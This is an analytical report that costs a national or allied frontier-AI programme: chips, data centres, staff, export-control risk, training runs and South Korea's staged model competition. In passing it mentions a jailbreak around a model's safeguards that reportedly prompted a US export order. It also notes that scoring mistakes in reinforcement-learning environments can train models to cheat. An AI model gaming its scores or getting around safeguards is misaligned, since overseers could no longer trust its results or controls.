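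South Korea's earlier purchases allow a price comparison within the same chip generation. The government spent 1.5 trillion won on 13,000 GPUs in 2025 and 2.08 trillion won on 9,704 in 2026, according to *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급* (최, 2026), also in the Electronic Times. The average price rose from 115 million won to 214 million. The 2026 order contained 2,016 Rubins and 7,688 B300s, which are late Blackwell chips. If the Rubins cost no more than the 382 million won each budgeted for 2027, the B300s averaged at least 170 million won ($126,000) each. Cloud companies use this public money to buy, install and run the chips, so the prices include some operating costs.

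The large American cloud companies are at the cheap end. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Leicht expects 3 million chips to need 5–6 gigawatts, so each gigawatt would power 500,000–600,000 chips, at an up-front cost of $63,000–76,000 per chip.

| Buyer | Chip | What the price covers | Cost per chip |
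|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud company (Epoch AI) | Blackwell | Complete data centre | $63,000–76,000 |
| Allied project (Leicht) | Blackwell class | Complete data centre, with a premium | $92,000–100,000 |
| South Korea, 2026 | B300 | Purchase, installation and operation | At least $126,000 |
| Bernstein's estimate | Rubin | Rack only | $126,000 |
| South Korea, 2027 | Rubin | Rack, infrastructure and expected price rises | $283,000 |

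Leicht's price for Blackwell chips lies between what an experienced American buyer pays and what a government that orders a few thousand at a time has paid. Three million chips would cost about $190 billion at the low end of that range and $380 billion at the South Korean price. The higher figure would raise the whole budget to nearly $600 billion.

### Sites and power

In an earlier estimate, Epoch AI put the cost of a data centre at $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else per gigawatt of server power. Buildings and power connections last for many years, while chips lose value as better ones appear. In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt site, the yearly cost, including depreciation, is $8.5 billion. It rises to about $13 billion if the hardware lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. The fallback value of the compute stage also depends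 on how long the hardware lasts. If it lasts three years, the first chips bought in a four-year programme will be worth little by the end.

Electricity is a small item by comparison. A site of 5–6 gigawatts running at 71% of capacity would use $2.6–3.1 billion of electricity a year at the average American industrial price in Epoch AI's model, 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Leicht budgets $3 billion, which would pay for about one year of full operation. The clusters would start up gradually, but four years of electricity would probably cost more than $3 billion, especially in countries where power is more expensive. Doubling the electricity budget would add less than 1% to the total.

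Time is the more serious constraint on sites. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank where Leicht is a fellow, modelled the finances of data centres and found that how quickly a site got power mattered more than energy prices or tax breaks. A one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt site in the United States more than $500 million over its life. Leicht's benchmark for building a big data centre is 18 to 24 months.

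South Korea has run into this constraint at a far smaller scale. Its 10,080 Rubins would need about 25 megawatts, based on NVIDIA's specification of 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt site. That is less than a two-hundredth of the power the allied project would need. But 최 reported in July that it was uncertain whether the country could find enough data-centre space to run them all at once, and quoted an industry source who doubts that it can take delivery of so many by next year. A government that has the money and the chips may still fail at the compute stage, or finish it late, because it lacks data-centre space.

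### People

Leicht estimates that about seven founders would share $2.5 billion, or some $360 million each. A group of 150 senior researchers would cost $10 billion over four years, and 3,000 technical staff about $40 billion. Compensating recruits for unvested shares in their current employers, which they do not yet fully own and would lose by leaving, would add at least $10 billion. The total is $62.5 billion, which Leicht rounds up to $65 billion.

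Some of Leicht's figures are inconsistent. Leicht expects to pay senior researchers $5–8 million a year each, which would total $3–4.8 billion for 150 of them over four years, but the budget allots $10 billion, or nearly $17 million a year each. The discrepancy is little more than 1% of the total budget. Technical staff would average $3.3 million a year, which Leicht justifies on the grounds that they would not receive shares that might one day make them rich.

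Compensation for lost shares is harder to estimate because it rises with the value of the American laboratories. Mowshowitz attributes an $80 billion accounting loss at Anthropic to the rising price of its stock, which forced the company to revalue notes that convert into shares. The same rise makes an employee's unvested shares more expensive to replace. A government that budgets in one year and recruits in the next may find that compensating the same people costs twice as much.

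Audited accounts are a better guide to pay than press reports of individual offers. American companies must disclose share-based pay when they list, so Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, after Leicht's budget, can be used to check that budget. The Hong Kong prospectuses of Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, are useful because they cover companies that built models outside the American pay market. However, dividing staff costs by the number of employees gives only an average, and the tree needs what it costs to employ the few people without whom the team would fail.

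Higher pay does little to speed up the training of researchers. A doctorate alone takes several years, so a four-year programme has to hire most of its senior people from existing laboratories. Leicht wants mainly former employees of frontier laboratories anyway, because they bring methods that their employers have not published. The supply of such people may be shrinking as laboratories restrict what each team knows and rely more on their own AI systems. If so, the odds of success at the talent stage fall with each year of delay, whatever the government offers.

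South Korea's budget includes 25 billion won, or less than $20 million, for a programme to develop frontier AI talent, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. That is about 5% of what Leicht would pay a single founder. The comparison is unfair to South Korea, because companies there pay their own engineers, and the public budget is therefore a poor guide to the cost of the talent stage.

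A successful talent stage does not guarantee a lasting asset either. Chatham House gives the example of DeepMind, a company that grew out of British research before Google bought it for around $500 million in 2014. Skilled people then moved steadily to the United States or from British universities into industry. In the tree, a trained team's fallback value should therefore decline quickly once the government stops funding the next stage, unless other employers in the country can use its members.

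### What a later start costs

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht estimated that taking six months to approve the budget would add at least $100 billion to it. By then, the coalition would be competing for fewer unsold chips, American laboratories would be further ahead and less willing to sell it AI agents, and Washington would be more alert to the project. Leicht then imagined a second round of negotiations, about a budget of $600 billion, and the price rising to close to $1 trillion by the time they ended.

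The $100 billion increase is a spoken guess, and market prices support only part of it. Nvidia recently warned customers of price increases of about 15%, according to Money Today. A 15% rise would add $41–45 billion to Leicht's estimate for chips. For the increase to reach $100 billion, the project would also have to buy more chips or pay more for staff and access. It might well need more chips, because it aims to match the leaders and they are still building.

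Memory is one reason to expect chip prices to stay high. Epoch AI calculates that high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. Money Today (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that supply will remain short in 2027 even if shipments grow by 50–60%. Nvidia has reportedly considered putting less memory in a later Rubin chip so it can make more units.

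The Carnegie Endowment's and Leicht's figures for delay measure different things, so they should not be added together. The first is what an owner loses when a data centre opens a year late, and the second is how much more a government pays when it decides late. In the recursion, a late opening lowers the value of what the stage produces, while a late decision raises C(i). Neither figure applies to a country that wants only a model of fixed ability, because reaching that ability gets cheaper over time.

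### Permission to buy

Every estimate so far assumes that Nvidia delivers what a government orders. Delivery can fail because of a shortage or because the American government forbids it. Under American export controls, a company needs a licence to send listed goods or technology abroad. The rules can also treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The American government can refuse a licence, attach conditions to it, or extend the rules to a product they didn't previously cover.

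It extended them to AI models on 12 June 2026, with the order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Anthropic's other models stayed available. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and covered even foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

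The reason for the order remains disputed. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specifics, but that it understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had examined the technique and thought other public models could do the same things. Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht for 80,000 Hours, cited a Wired report that the order was partly a response to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that the administration accused of ties to China. Leicht thinks Washington acted for domestic security reasons and barely considered its allies.

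If Leicht is right, good behaviour cannot eliminate a friendly country's risk of being cut off. A contract does not eliminate it either. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. The project would face this risk with the foreign AI agents for which Leicht budgets $3 billion, and which would write much of its code until it had a good model of its own.

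Its relevance to chips is less certain. Leicht thinks that chips would be easy to control, since one American firm dominates the supply, the legal powers exist and American buyers would take any chips that foreigners could not buy. Washington has allowed some sales to China partly for fear that a ban would push China to develop its own chips, but it has no such fear about Europe. Controls may be less likely, however, because a chip is not dangerous in the way a hacking tool is, and Nvidia wants many customers and has more influence with the administration than Anthropic does. One cut-off of two models, which lasted 19 days for the more widely used one, is too little evidence to estimate how likely a chip cut-off is.

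A government can still work out which probabilities would change its decision. Suppose a licence takes a year to obtain and the government pays for chips only on delivery. If it builds the site in the meantime and Washington refuses the licence, it has spent $14 billion per gigawatt on buildings and power equipment with no chips to put in them. If it waits and Washington agrees, the site opens a year late, which costs about $5 billion per gigawatt if the Carnegie Endowment's figure scales up. Waiting costs nothing if Washington refuses, because there is no opening to delay. If p is the chance of refusal, building straight away has the lower expected cost when 14 × p is less than 5 × (1 − p), which is when p is below 5/19, or about 26%.

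Contract terms change that threshold considerably. If the government could recover half the cost of the empty site by leasing it to someone else, it should build at once unless the chance of refusal exceeded 5/12, or 42%. If it had paid for the chips in advance with no refund, it would risk all $44 billion and should wait if the chance of refusal exceeded 5/49, or about 10%. The $5 billion for a year's delay is a commercial estimate for an American site, so a country with an urgent defence need would value the lost year more highly and accept more risk.

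A programme also needs export permission more than once, because chips arrive in batches. If exports have a 90% chance of continuing each year and any ban is permanent, the country has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of receiving all four yearly batches. On average, it would receive 77% of its chips. Modelling delivery as all or nothing would miss the value of a partial cluster, which may be enough for a base model though not for a frontier attempt.

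Washington may also become less likely to permit chip sales as the programme succeeds. Leicht expects it to dismiss the project at first and to worry once the project produces results. The tree should therefore use the probability that chips arrive given that the base model is good, which may be lower than the probability that they arrive today. This is a reason to order chips early, which conflicts with the earlier advice to test the team before buying the hardware.

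Leicht's answer is to threaten retaliation. The coalition would hold back the Dutch machines that print the finest circuits, along with raw materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory chips. Nvidia depends on these supplies, so it would have a reason to lobby for the coalition. Leicht considers this highly risky. A coalition that uses its leverage to obtain chips also cannot use it again to secure access to American models, a loss that the $500 billion figure does not include.

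## What a base model and a frontier attempt cost

Engineers, chips and sites have market prices, but nobody quotes a price for a finished model. An analyst therefore has to estimate the cost of the last two stages from training records, which show how much computing went into particular models, and company accounts, which show a developer's total spending. Training records work best for small public models, whose developers publish almost everything, and accounts for the leading laboratories, which publish very little about individual runs.

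### How to cost a training run

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert a run into dollars with this formula:

Cost = operations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For most language models, the number of operations is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Peak speed is in operations per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

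A training run of 10²⁶ operations on Blackwell chips needs about 41 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips for 86 days. This assumes that each chip has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 30% utilisation, which gives 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. South Korea's B300s, at $126,000 each, cost about $3 per chip-hour if they last five years, so the run would cost $123 million. A large American cloud company that pays $8.5 billion a year for a site with 500,000–600,000 chips pays about $1.75 per chip-hour and could do the same run for about $72 million.

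Utilisation and price are the uncertain inputs. For the H800, a chip from the generation before Blackwell, Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15–35% and a price of $1.50–3.00 an hour, where each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. At 35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost $120 million. At 15% and $3.00, they cost $560 million. Both inputs are unlikely to be extreme at once, so the 10th-to-90th-percentile range for the cost is narrower, spanning about a factor of three.

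The cost of an operation also depends on the type of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, it attempts tasks and learns from its scores, and the chips spend much of their time generating the attempts. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5–20% for this phase in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. At the midpoint of each range, an operation of reinforcement learning costs two to seven times as much as one of pre-training. The number of operations alone therefore understates the cost of a model that had a lot of reinforcement learning.

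If a government bought its chips at the compute stage, the decision tree should not count their cost again when it prices a training run. It should charge the run the full hourly price only if the government could otherwise have leased or sold those chips. If nobody else would use the cluster, the run costs only staff, electricity and repairs.

### Small public models

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published the best-known training record. Training its V3 model of December 2024 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which DeepSeek priced at $2 each, for a total of $5.6 million. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which required about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. From these figures, the formula gives a utilisation of about 22%, in the middle of Denain and Wu's range. DeepSeek stated that the $5.6 million excluded its earlier research and trial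 runs, but many people who repeated the figure left this out.

The larger version of Switzerland's Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Sweden's GPT-SW3, an earlier model for the Nordic languages, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 320 billion tokens. The table prices both at $2 per chip-hour and 30% utilisation on chips as fast as the H800, although both teams used public supercomputers and did not pay these amounts.

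| Model | Operations | Final run | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SW3 (Sweden) | 7.7 × 10²² | $0.14 million | Smaller versions, collecting Nordic text, staff |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $5.6 million | Earlier research, trial runs, staff |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | $12 million | The smaller version, trial runs, staff |
| GPT-4.5 (United States) | Unpublished | $130 million to $1.2 billion | Trial runs, staff |

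The cost range for GPT-4.5 assumes that 40,000–100,000 H100 chips ran for 90–165 days at $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour. Epoch AI used these inputs because it knew more about OpenAI's cluster than about the number of operations. Multiplying all the low values and then all the high ones gives the two ends of the range, which differ by a factor of about nine. For DeepSeek-V3, the number of chip-hours is known and only the hourly price is debatable.

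These records alone understate the cost of the base-model stage, because the cost of a final run leaves out the earlier work of finding out what to do. Apertus' final run would cost only about as much as 42 of the Rubin GPUs in South Korea's 2027 budget.

### Why the final run is a small part of the bill

Before a final run, developers test ideas at several sizes, generate artificial training data, and train models they never release. Some jobs fail and have to start again. Denain and Wu compared this wider research and development (R&D) spending with the cost of final runs at three companies. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, and MiniMax had disclosed their R&D computing costs when they listed in Hong Kong.

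| Company and period | Computing for R&D | Share spent on final runs | R&D bill as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4 |

The OpenAI row is the least certain. Epoch AI took it from press reports that the company would spend $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on serving customers, and $1 billion on research computing spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed this meant two years, so it doubled the $1 billion and arrived at $5 billion for R&D. Without the doubling, final runs would be 12% of the R&D total. The reports also relied on documents from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

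The OpenAI share also depends on outside estimates of what the final runs cost. If those runs actually cost half the estimate, their share was about 5% and the multiple about 20. The error in the multiple cancels the error in the estimate when an analyst multiplies the two, but not when the analyst applies the multiple to a run whose true cost is known, such as DeepSeek's. For a national base model, the two Chinese companies are the better guide, because they published most of their models and worked at a similar scale.

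A country that follows the leaders could in principle spend less on experiments, since others have already found what works. MiniMax's low multiple fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. They also mention Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. A government that would not do this should probably plan for a multiple closer to Z.ai's.

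Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, has become a large expense. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model, but o3 had far more reinforcement learning and scored 149 to GPT-4.5's 137 on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many tests. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on data that Anthropic released in December, gives these scores and reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, or sets of tasks with automatic scoring. Somebody has to build and check each environment, and a scoring mistake can train the model to cheat. A national team can copy a published model design in an afternoon, but few laboratories publish their environments.

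The newest expense is using AI agents to do the research. In one week of July 2026, AI-driven work took up about 12% of Anthropic's R&D computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If that figure is mostly the cost of running agents, the same share of Leicht's $15 billion rented cluster would be $1.8 billion, close to the $2 billion that a one-year test would spend on foreign agents. However, Anthropic runs its agents at cost, while a national team without a good model of its own has to pay the price another developer sets.

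### What the leaders spend now

Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected spending on R&D computing at about $9 billion for 2025, up from $5 billion in 2024. Yet the final training run for GPT-5, released in 2025, used less computing than the one for GPT-4.5. An analyst who looked only at final runs would have wrongly concluded that frontier development was getting cheaper.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing of all kinds in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's spending is similar in size. 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) cites the company's filing for a third-quarter figure of $9.9 billion for computing and infrastructure. That is more than the $8.9 billion that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives for the first half of the year.

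Much of this money pays for serving customers, which a frontier attempt does not strictly need. The accounts show that OpenAI spent about 74% of its computing bill on R&D in 2024 ($5 billion of $6.8 billion) and about 54% in 2025 ($9 billion of roughly $17 billion). If the share in 2026 is between a third and a half at both companies, R&D computing will cost OpenAI $17–25 billion this year and Anthropic $13–20 billion at its third-quarter rate. The assumed share is a guess extrapolated from two data points, but even at a quarter, Anthropic would spend $10 billion on R&D computing.

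Customers pay most of this cost for the leading companies. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion of it, so its revenue has covered nearly all its costs. A national project with few customers would have to pay the full cost itself. The tree should therefore subtract any revenue expected during the frontier attempt from the cost of the attempt. That revenue is close to zero if only the government uses the model.

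About $5 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter bill went on computing under short-term commitments, which, according to the filing, "currently costs significantly more" than computing under multi-year deals. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that this helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. A government that rents chips for short periods so that it can stop after any stage has to pay the same kind of premium. In the two-stage example, the right to stop was worth 50, so it would be worth paying any premium below that.

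### Two prices moving in opposite directions

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given score on a test falls about 13-fold a year. The rate depends heavily on the test. Scoring 75% on a set of doctoral-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one group of researchers who found an equally wide spread, with the cost of a correct answer falling 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on a harder one.

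These prices are for using a model, not for training it. They fall partly because developers get the same ability from smaller models, and partly because chips improve and suppliers compete. The cost of training a model to a given ability has fallen more slowly, if the 2024 estimate that the necessary computing halves every eight months is right. At that rate, the computing needed falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, before any improvement in chips. DeepSeek-V3 roughly fits this estimate, since it used about a sixth as many operations as GPT-4 had needed two years earlier.

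Applying the 13-fold rate to the cost of training a national base model would greatly exaggerate the benefit of waiting. If a run costs $100 million today, training a model of the same ability next year would cost about $8 million at the 13-fold rate but $36 million at the slower one.

The 13-fold annual fall in price applies to the fallback value instead. Part of a national base model's value is the money the country saves by not renting an equivalent model from abroad. If renting would cost ministries $130 million this year, the same amount of use would cost $10 million next year. That saving therefore shrinks within a year or two, leaving mostly the value of having a model that no foreign government can switch off.

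Meanwhile, spending at the frontier is rising. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) compares the company's compute spending of $433 million in 2023 with an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and estimates that OpenAI's is tripling each year. Those totals include computing for customers, so they probably overstate the growth of R&D computing. OpenAI's R&D computing grew 1.8-fold from 2024 to 2025, if its projection for 2025 was right.

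### Anthropic's disclosure

Laboratories usually keep the size of their training runs secret, so outsiders estimate it from chip purchases, model prices and speed. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outside estimates have typically been too high. At the $3 an hour used above, 10²⁶ operations cost $123 million, little more than 1% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter.

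Kaplan attributes the growth in ability more to better algorithms than to bigger runs. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning all use it.

The disclosure covers only "most" Claude models, so the largest may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOPs. It also may not apply to other laboratories. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it cannot see their data.

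In the comments under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov revises an earlier guess that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, equivalent to about 50,000 H100 chips. After the disclosure, Nesov reduced the hardware estimate to about 25,000 H100s. Nesov also now assumes 16-bit operations, which take a chip longer than the 8-bit ones assumed before. The earlier guess was therefore too high by at least a factor of three in operations, but only by about a factor of two in money. Nesov also thinks that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 may have exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

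How much this changes a decision tree depends on how the analyst estimated the cost of the frontier attempt. An analyst who took an estimated run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations ($370 million at $3 an hour) and multiplied its cost by ten to cover research would get $3.7 billion. With the run corrected to 10²⁶ operations, the total falls to $1.2 billion. Both totals are far below the $13–20 billion a year estimated from Anthropic's accounts, because a leading laboratory trains many models a year. Even ten runs of 10²⁶ operations would cost less than a tenth of that annual amount. The tree should use the estimate from the accounts, which doesn't depend on the size of a single run.

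If outsiders overestimate the computing behind a frontier model, they will also wrongly conclude that a country with a modest cluster has no chance. But if the leaders use less computing than assumed, more of their advantage must come from methods they don't publish. Correcting the estimate therefore makes the compute stage easier and the talent stage harder, and it isn't clear whether a country's overall odds rise or fall. The correction also matters for treaties that would set limits by counting operations.

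### How closely each stage can be costed

The base-model stage is the easier one. A run of 10²⁵ operations, somewhat larger than Apertus', costs $26 million at the middle of Denain and Wu's ranges. Multiplying by between 4 and 10 for research brings the computing bill to about $175 million, with a rough range of $90–350 million once the uncertainties in the run's cost and the multiplier are combined. MiniMax's and Z.ai's accounts provide a separate check, showing that they spent $141 million and $216 million on R&D computing in a year. Z.ai's true figure was somewhat higher, since Denain and Wu could not include the equipment it owned.

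These figures exclude staff, data and the risk that a first-time team wastes more computing than an experienced one. Even so, $350 million is only about an eighth of what South Korea plans to spend on Rubin chips in 2027. Model size affects the cost more than all these uncertainties together, because a run of 10²⁶ operations would raise the range to $0.9–3.5 billion. Studying chip prices therefore cannot narrow the estimate until a government has decided what its base model must be able to do.

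The accounts suggest that a frontier attempt at 2026 levels would require $13–25 billion a year for R&D computing. A country that starts now will face the leaders of 2028. If their R&D spending grows by a factor of 1.8 to 3 a year, the range for 2028 will be $42–225 billion. Leicht's 3 million chips would cost $43–51 billion a year to own and run, so they would match the leaders only if growth is near the slow end.

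A newcomer might also need to spend much less than the leaders if it can copy enough of their methods, or more if it makes enough mistakes. The cost of the frontier attempt is therefore known only to an order of magnitude. An analyst should solve the tree once with a cost of $20 billion a year and once with $200 billion. If the government would attempt the frontier at the lower cost but not at the higher one, its decision depends on a cost that nobody yet knows.

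## A programme with real decision points: South Korea

South Korea runs its AI programme in rounds, most of which have a known cost, a scoring system and a date. In June 2025 its science ministry launched a project to build a national foundation model and chose five company-led teams. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that their target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026) adds that the comparison is with models released in the previous six months, so the target rises as better models come out.

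The ministry supplies chips and data, and the companies bring their own engineers. An evaluation after each round removes the weakest teams. The plan was to have two finalists left after three evaluations and to support them until the end of 2027.

### From five teams to three

In January 2026 the first evaluation eliminated the teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI. The government then changed its rules to admit a replacement, and in February it chose Motif Technologies, a start-up that had not been among the original five. Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that the ministry dropped Motif on 18 August and kept the other three teams.

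Motif's model scored highest on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into a score out of 100. It scored 47, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research. The ministry pointed out that Motif's model ranked tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China.

The index supplied only 25 of the 100 points in the evaluation. A Korean benchmark supplied another 15, a panel of ten experts 35, and users 25. 이 (2026), in *[시론] 모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*, a column by an adjunct professor at Gachon University, gives Motif's marks for each part:

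| Part | Maximum | Average of four teams | Gap between top and bottom | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 | 24.6 |
| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 | 27.1 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 | 14.1 |
| Total | 100 | 68.8 | 4.8 | 65.8 |

SK Telecom came first with 70.6, followed by Upstage with 69.9 and LG with 69.0. Motif led on benchmarks but came last with both experts and users.

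The user evaluation appears to have been decisive, although Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister in charge, told reporters that no single part had been, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. On benchmarks and expert reviews together, Motif had 51.7 points and the other three teams averaged about 51.2, so at least one of them was behind Motif, and the ministry would have dropped a different team without the users' marks.

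### Motif's objection

Motif at first accepted the result but objected nine days later (유, 2026, *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*). It asked for the detailed scores, a reassessment and an explanation of how the experts had judged. It also asked whether users could see which company's model they were testing. It did not ask to rejoin the competition, according to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026).

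One complaint was that Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about four marks in the evaluation. The marks fit a direct conversion from a score out of 100 to a mark out of 25, which made each index point worth a quarter of a mark. The ministry could instead have given the best of the four models the full 25 marks and scaled the others in proportion. Each index point would then have been worth about 0.53 of a mark, and Motif would have finished more than a mark ahead of LG. The two would have tied if each index point had been worth about 0.45 of a mark. The elimination therefore depended on a choice of scale that was unrelated to either model.

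The column in ZDNet Korea defends the scale. It argues that nobody knows what a gap of a given size on the index means, and that a government should not let a private foreign company's index decide a national competition. The index also tests only English text. Motif was suspected of training for the test because it had bought a dataset related to the index. Motif denied this, and Artificial Analysis told the ministry that it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation. But the column concedes that written opinions from ten experts are a weak basis for 35 points and hard to reproduce.

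The ministry replied that the companies had agreed to the scoring beforehand, including an increase in the experts' marks for usability from 10 to 15. It said the project's purpose was to produce models that people would use. That evening it published the four total scores, which it had previously withheld, according to *과기부, 독파모 2차 평가 점수 공개···SKT 70.6점 1위* (선, 2026). It also promised a ruling within 15 days, although *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용* (서, 2026) reports that the review would focus on procedure and form. The ruling seems to have gone unreported. In September the other three teams began the next round without Motif.

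### What the evaluation measured

A model's usability mostly affects its fallback value, not the odds that the next stage will succeed. An existing model stays useful whether or not its developer gets more chips, so its popularity with users is a weak reason to fund the developer's next model.

A reasonable reply is that users notice whether a model calls tools reliably, follows instructions through a long task and recovers from mistakes. Short tests often miss these abilities, and a team that can produce them may well be better placed to reach the frontier. Some of the other credit is harder to defend this way. The ministry praised SK Telecom for large-scale commercial deployment and Upstage for putting its model into the Daum internet portal. These achievements reflect a company's customers and partners more than its researchers.

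Another weakness is that the evaluation ranked the teams without setting a pass mark. No team earned as many as 30 of the 40 points for benchmarks, yet three were certain to advance. The government also needs to know whether the best team is good enough to justify the next payment, which a ranking can't show. So far its evaluations have decided which teams continue, without the option of stopping the programme.

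안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 독파모 2차 평가가 남긴 것*, argues that dropping any of the four would have caused controversy, because the government had never decided what kind of project it was running. Giving 25 points to users made sense if the goal was a widely used Korean model, but not if it was to approach the frontier, because those points led to the removal of the team with the strongest international result.

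Keeping Motif as a fourth team would have been cheap. The ministry estimates that renting chips for each remaining team costs about 40 billion won ($30 million) for six months, which is 0.85% of the 4.7 trillion won it plans to put into a separate frontier programme. If a successful frontier model is worth at least 4.7 trillion won to the country, keeping Motif would have been worth the rent if it raised the chance of success by 0.85 percentage points. But chips were scarce, so the main drawback may have been fewer chips for the other three teams.

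### What each part costs

| Part of the programme | Cost to the government | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| First two rounds | More than 200 billion won ($150 million) | Support for the teams up to the August evaluation |
| Third round | About 120 billion won ($90 million) | About 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for each of three teams |
| Two finalists in 2027 | About 160 billion won ($120 million) at the same rent | 1,000 chips each for a year |
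| Frontier programme | 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) | About 10,000 Rubin chips and training data |

The figure for the first two rounds comes from 헤럴드경제 미주판's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026). The figure for the finalists is extrapolated from the third round.

Renting 1,000 chips for six months at 40 billion won works out at about $6.80 per chip-hour. That is more than twice the roughly $3 per hour it costs South Korea to own a late Blackwell chip, but the government can stop paying rent when it drops a team. At 30% utilisation, 1,000 of these chips could perform about 10²⁵ operations in six months. This is enough to train one base model somewhat larger than Switzerland's Apertus, with nothing left over for experiments. A team that wants to test its ideas first has to train a smaller model or find more chips.

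The frontier programme is on a different scale, with about 3.85 trillion won for chips and 0.8 trillion for data. According to 서's report on the 2027 budget, the data money would buy roughly one trillion high-quality tokens, at 0.8 won each. The data budget is nearly $600 million, about fifty times the estimated cost of Apertus' final training run, for a fifteenth as many tokens as that run used. Data is therefore too expensive to leave out of the cost of a frontier attempt.

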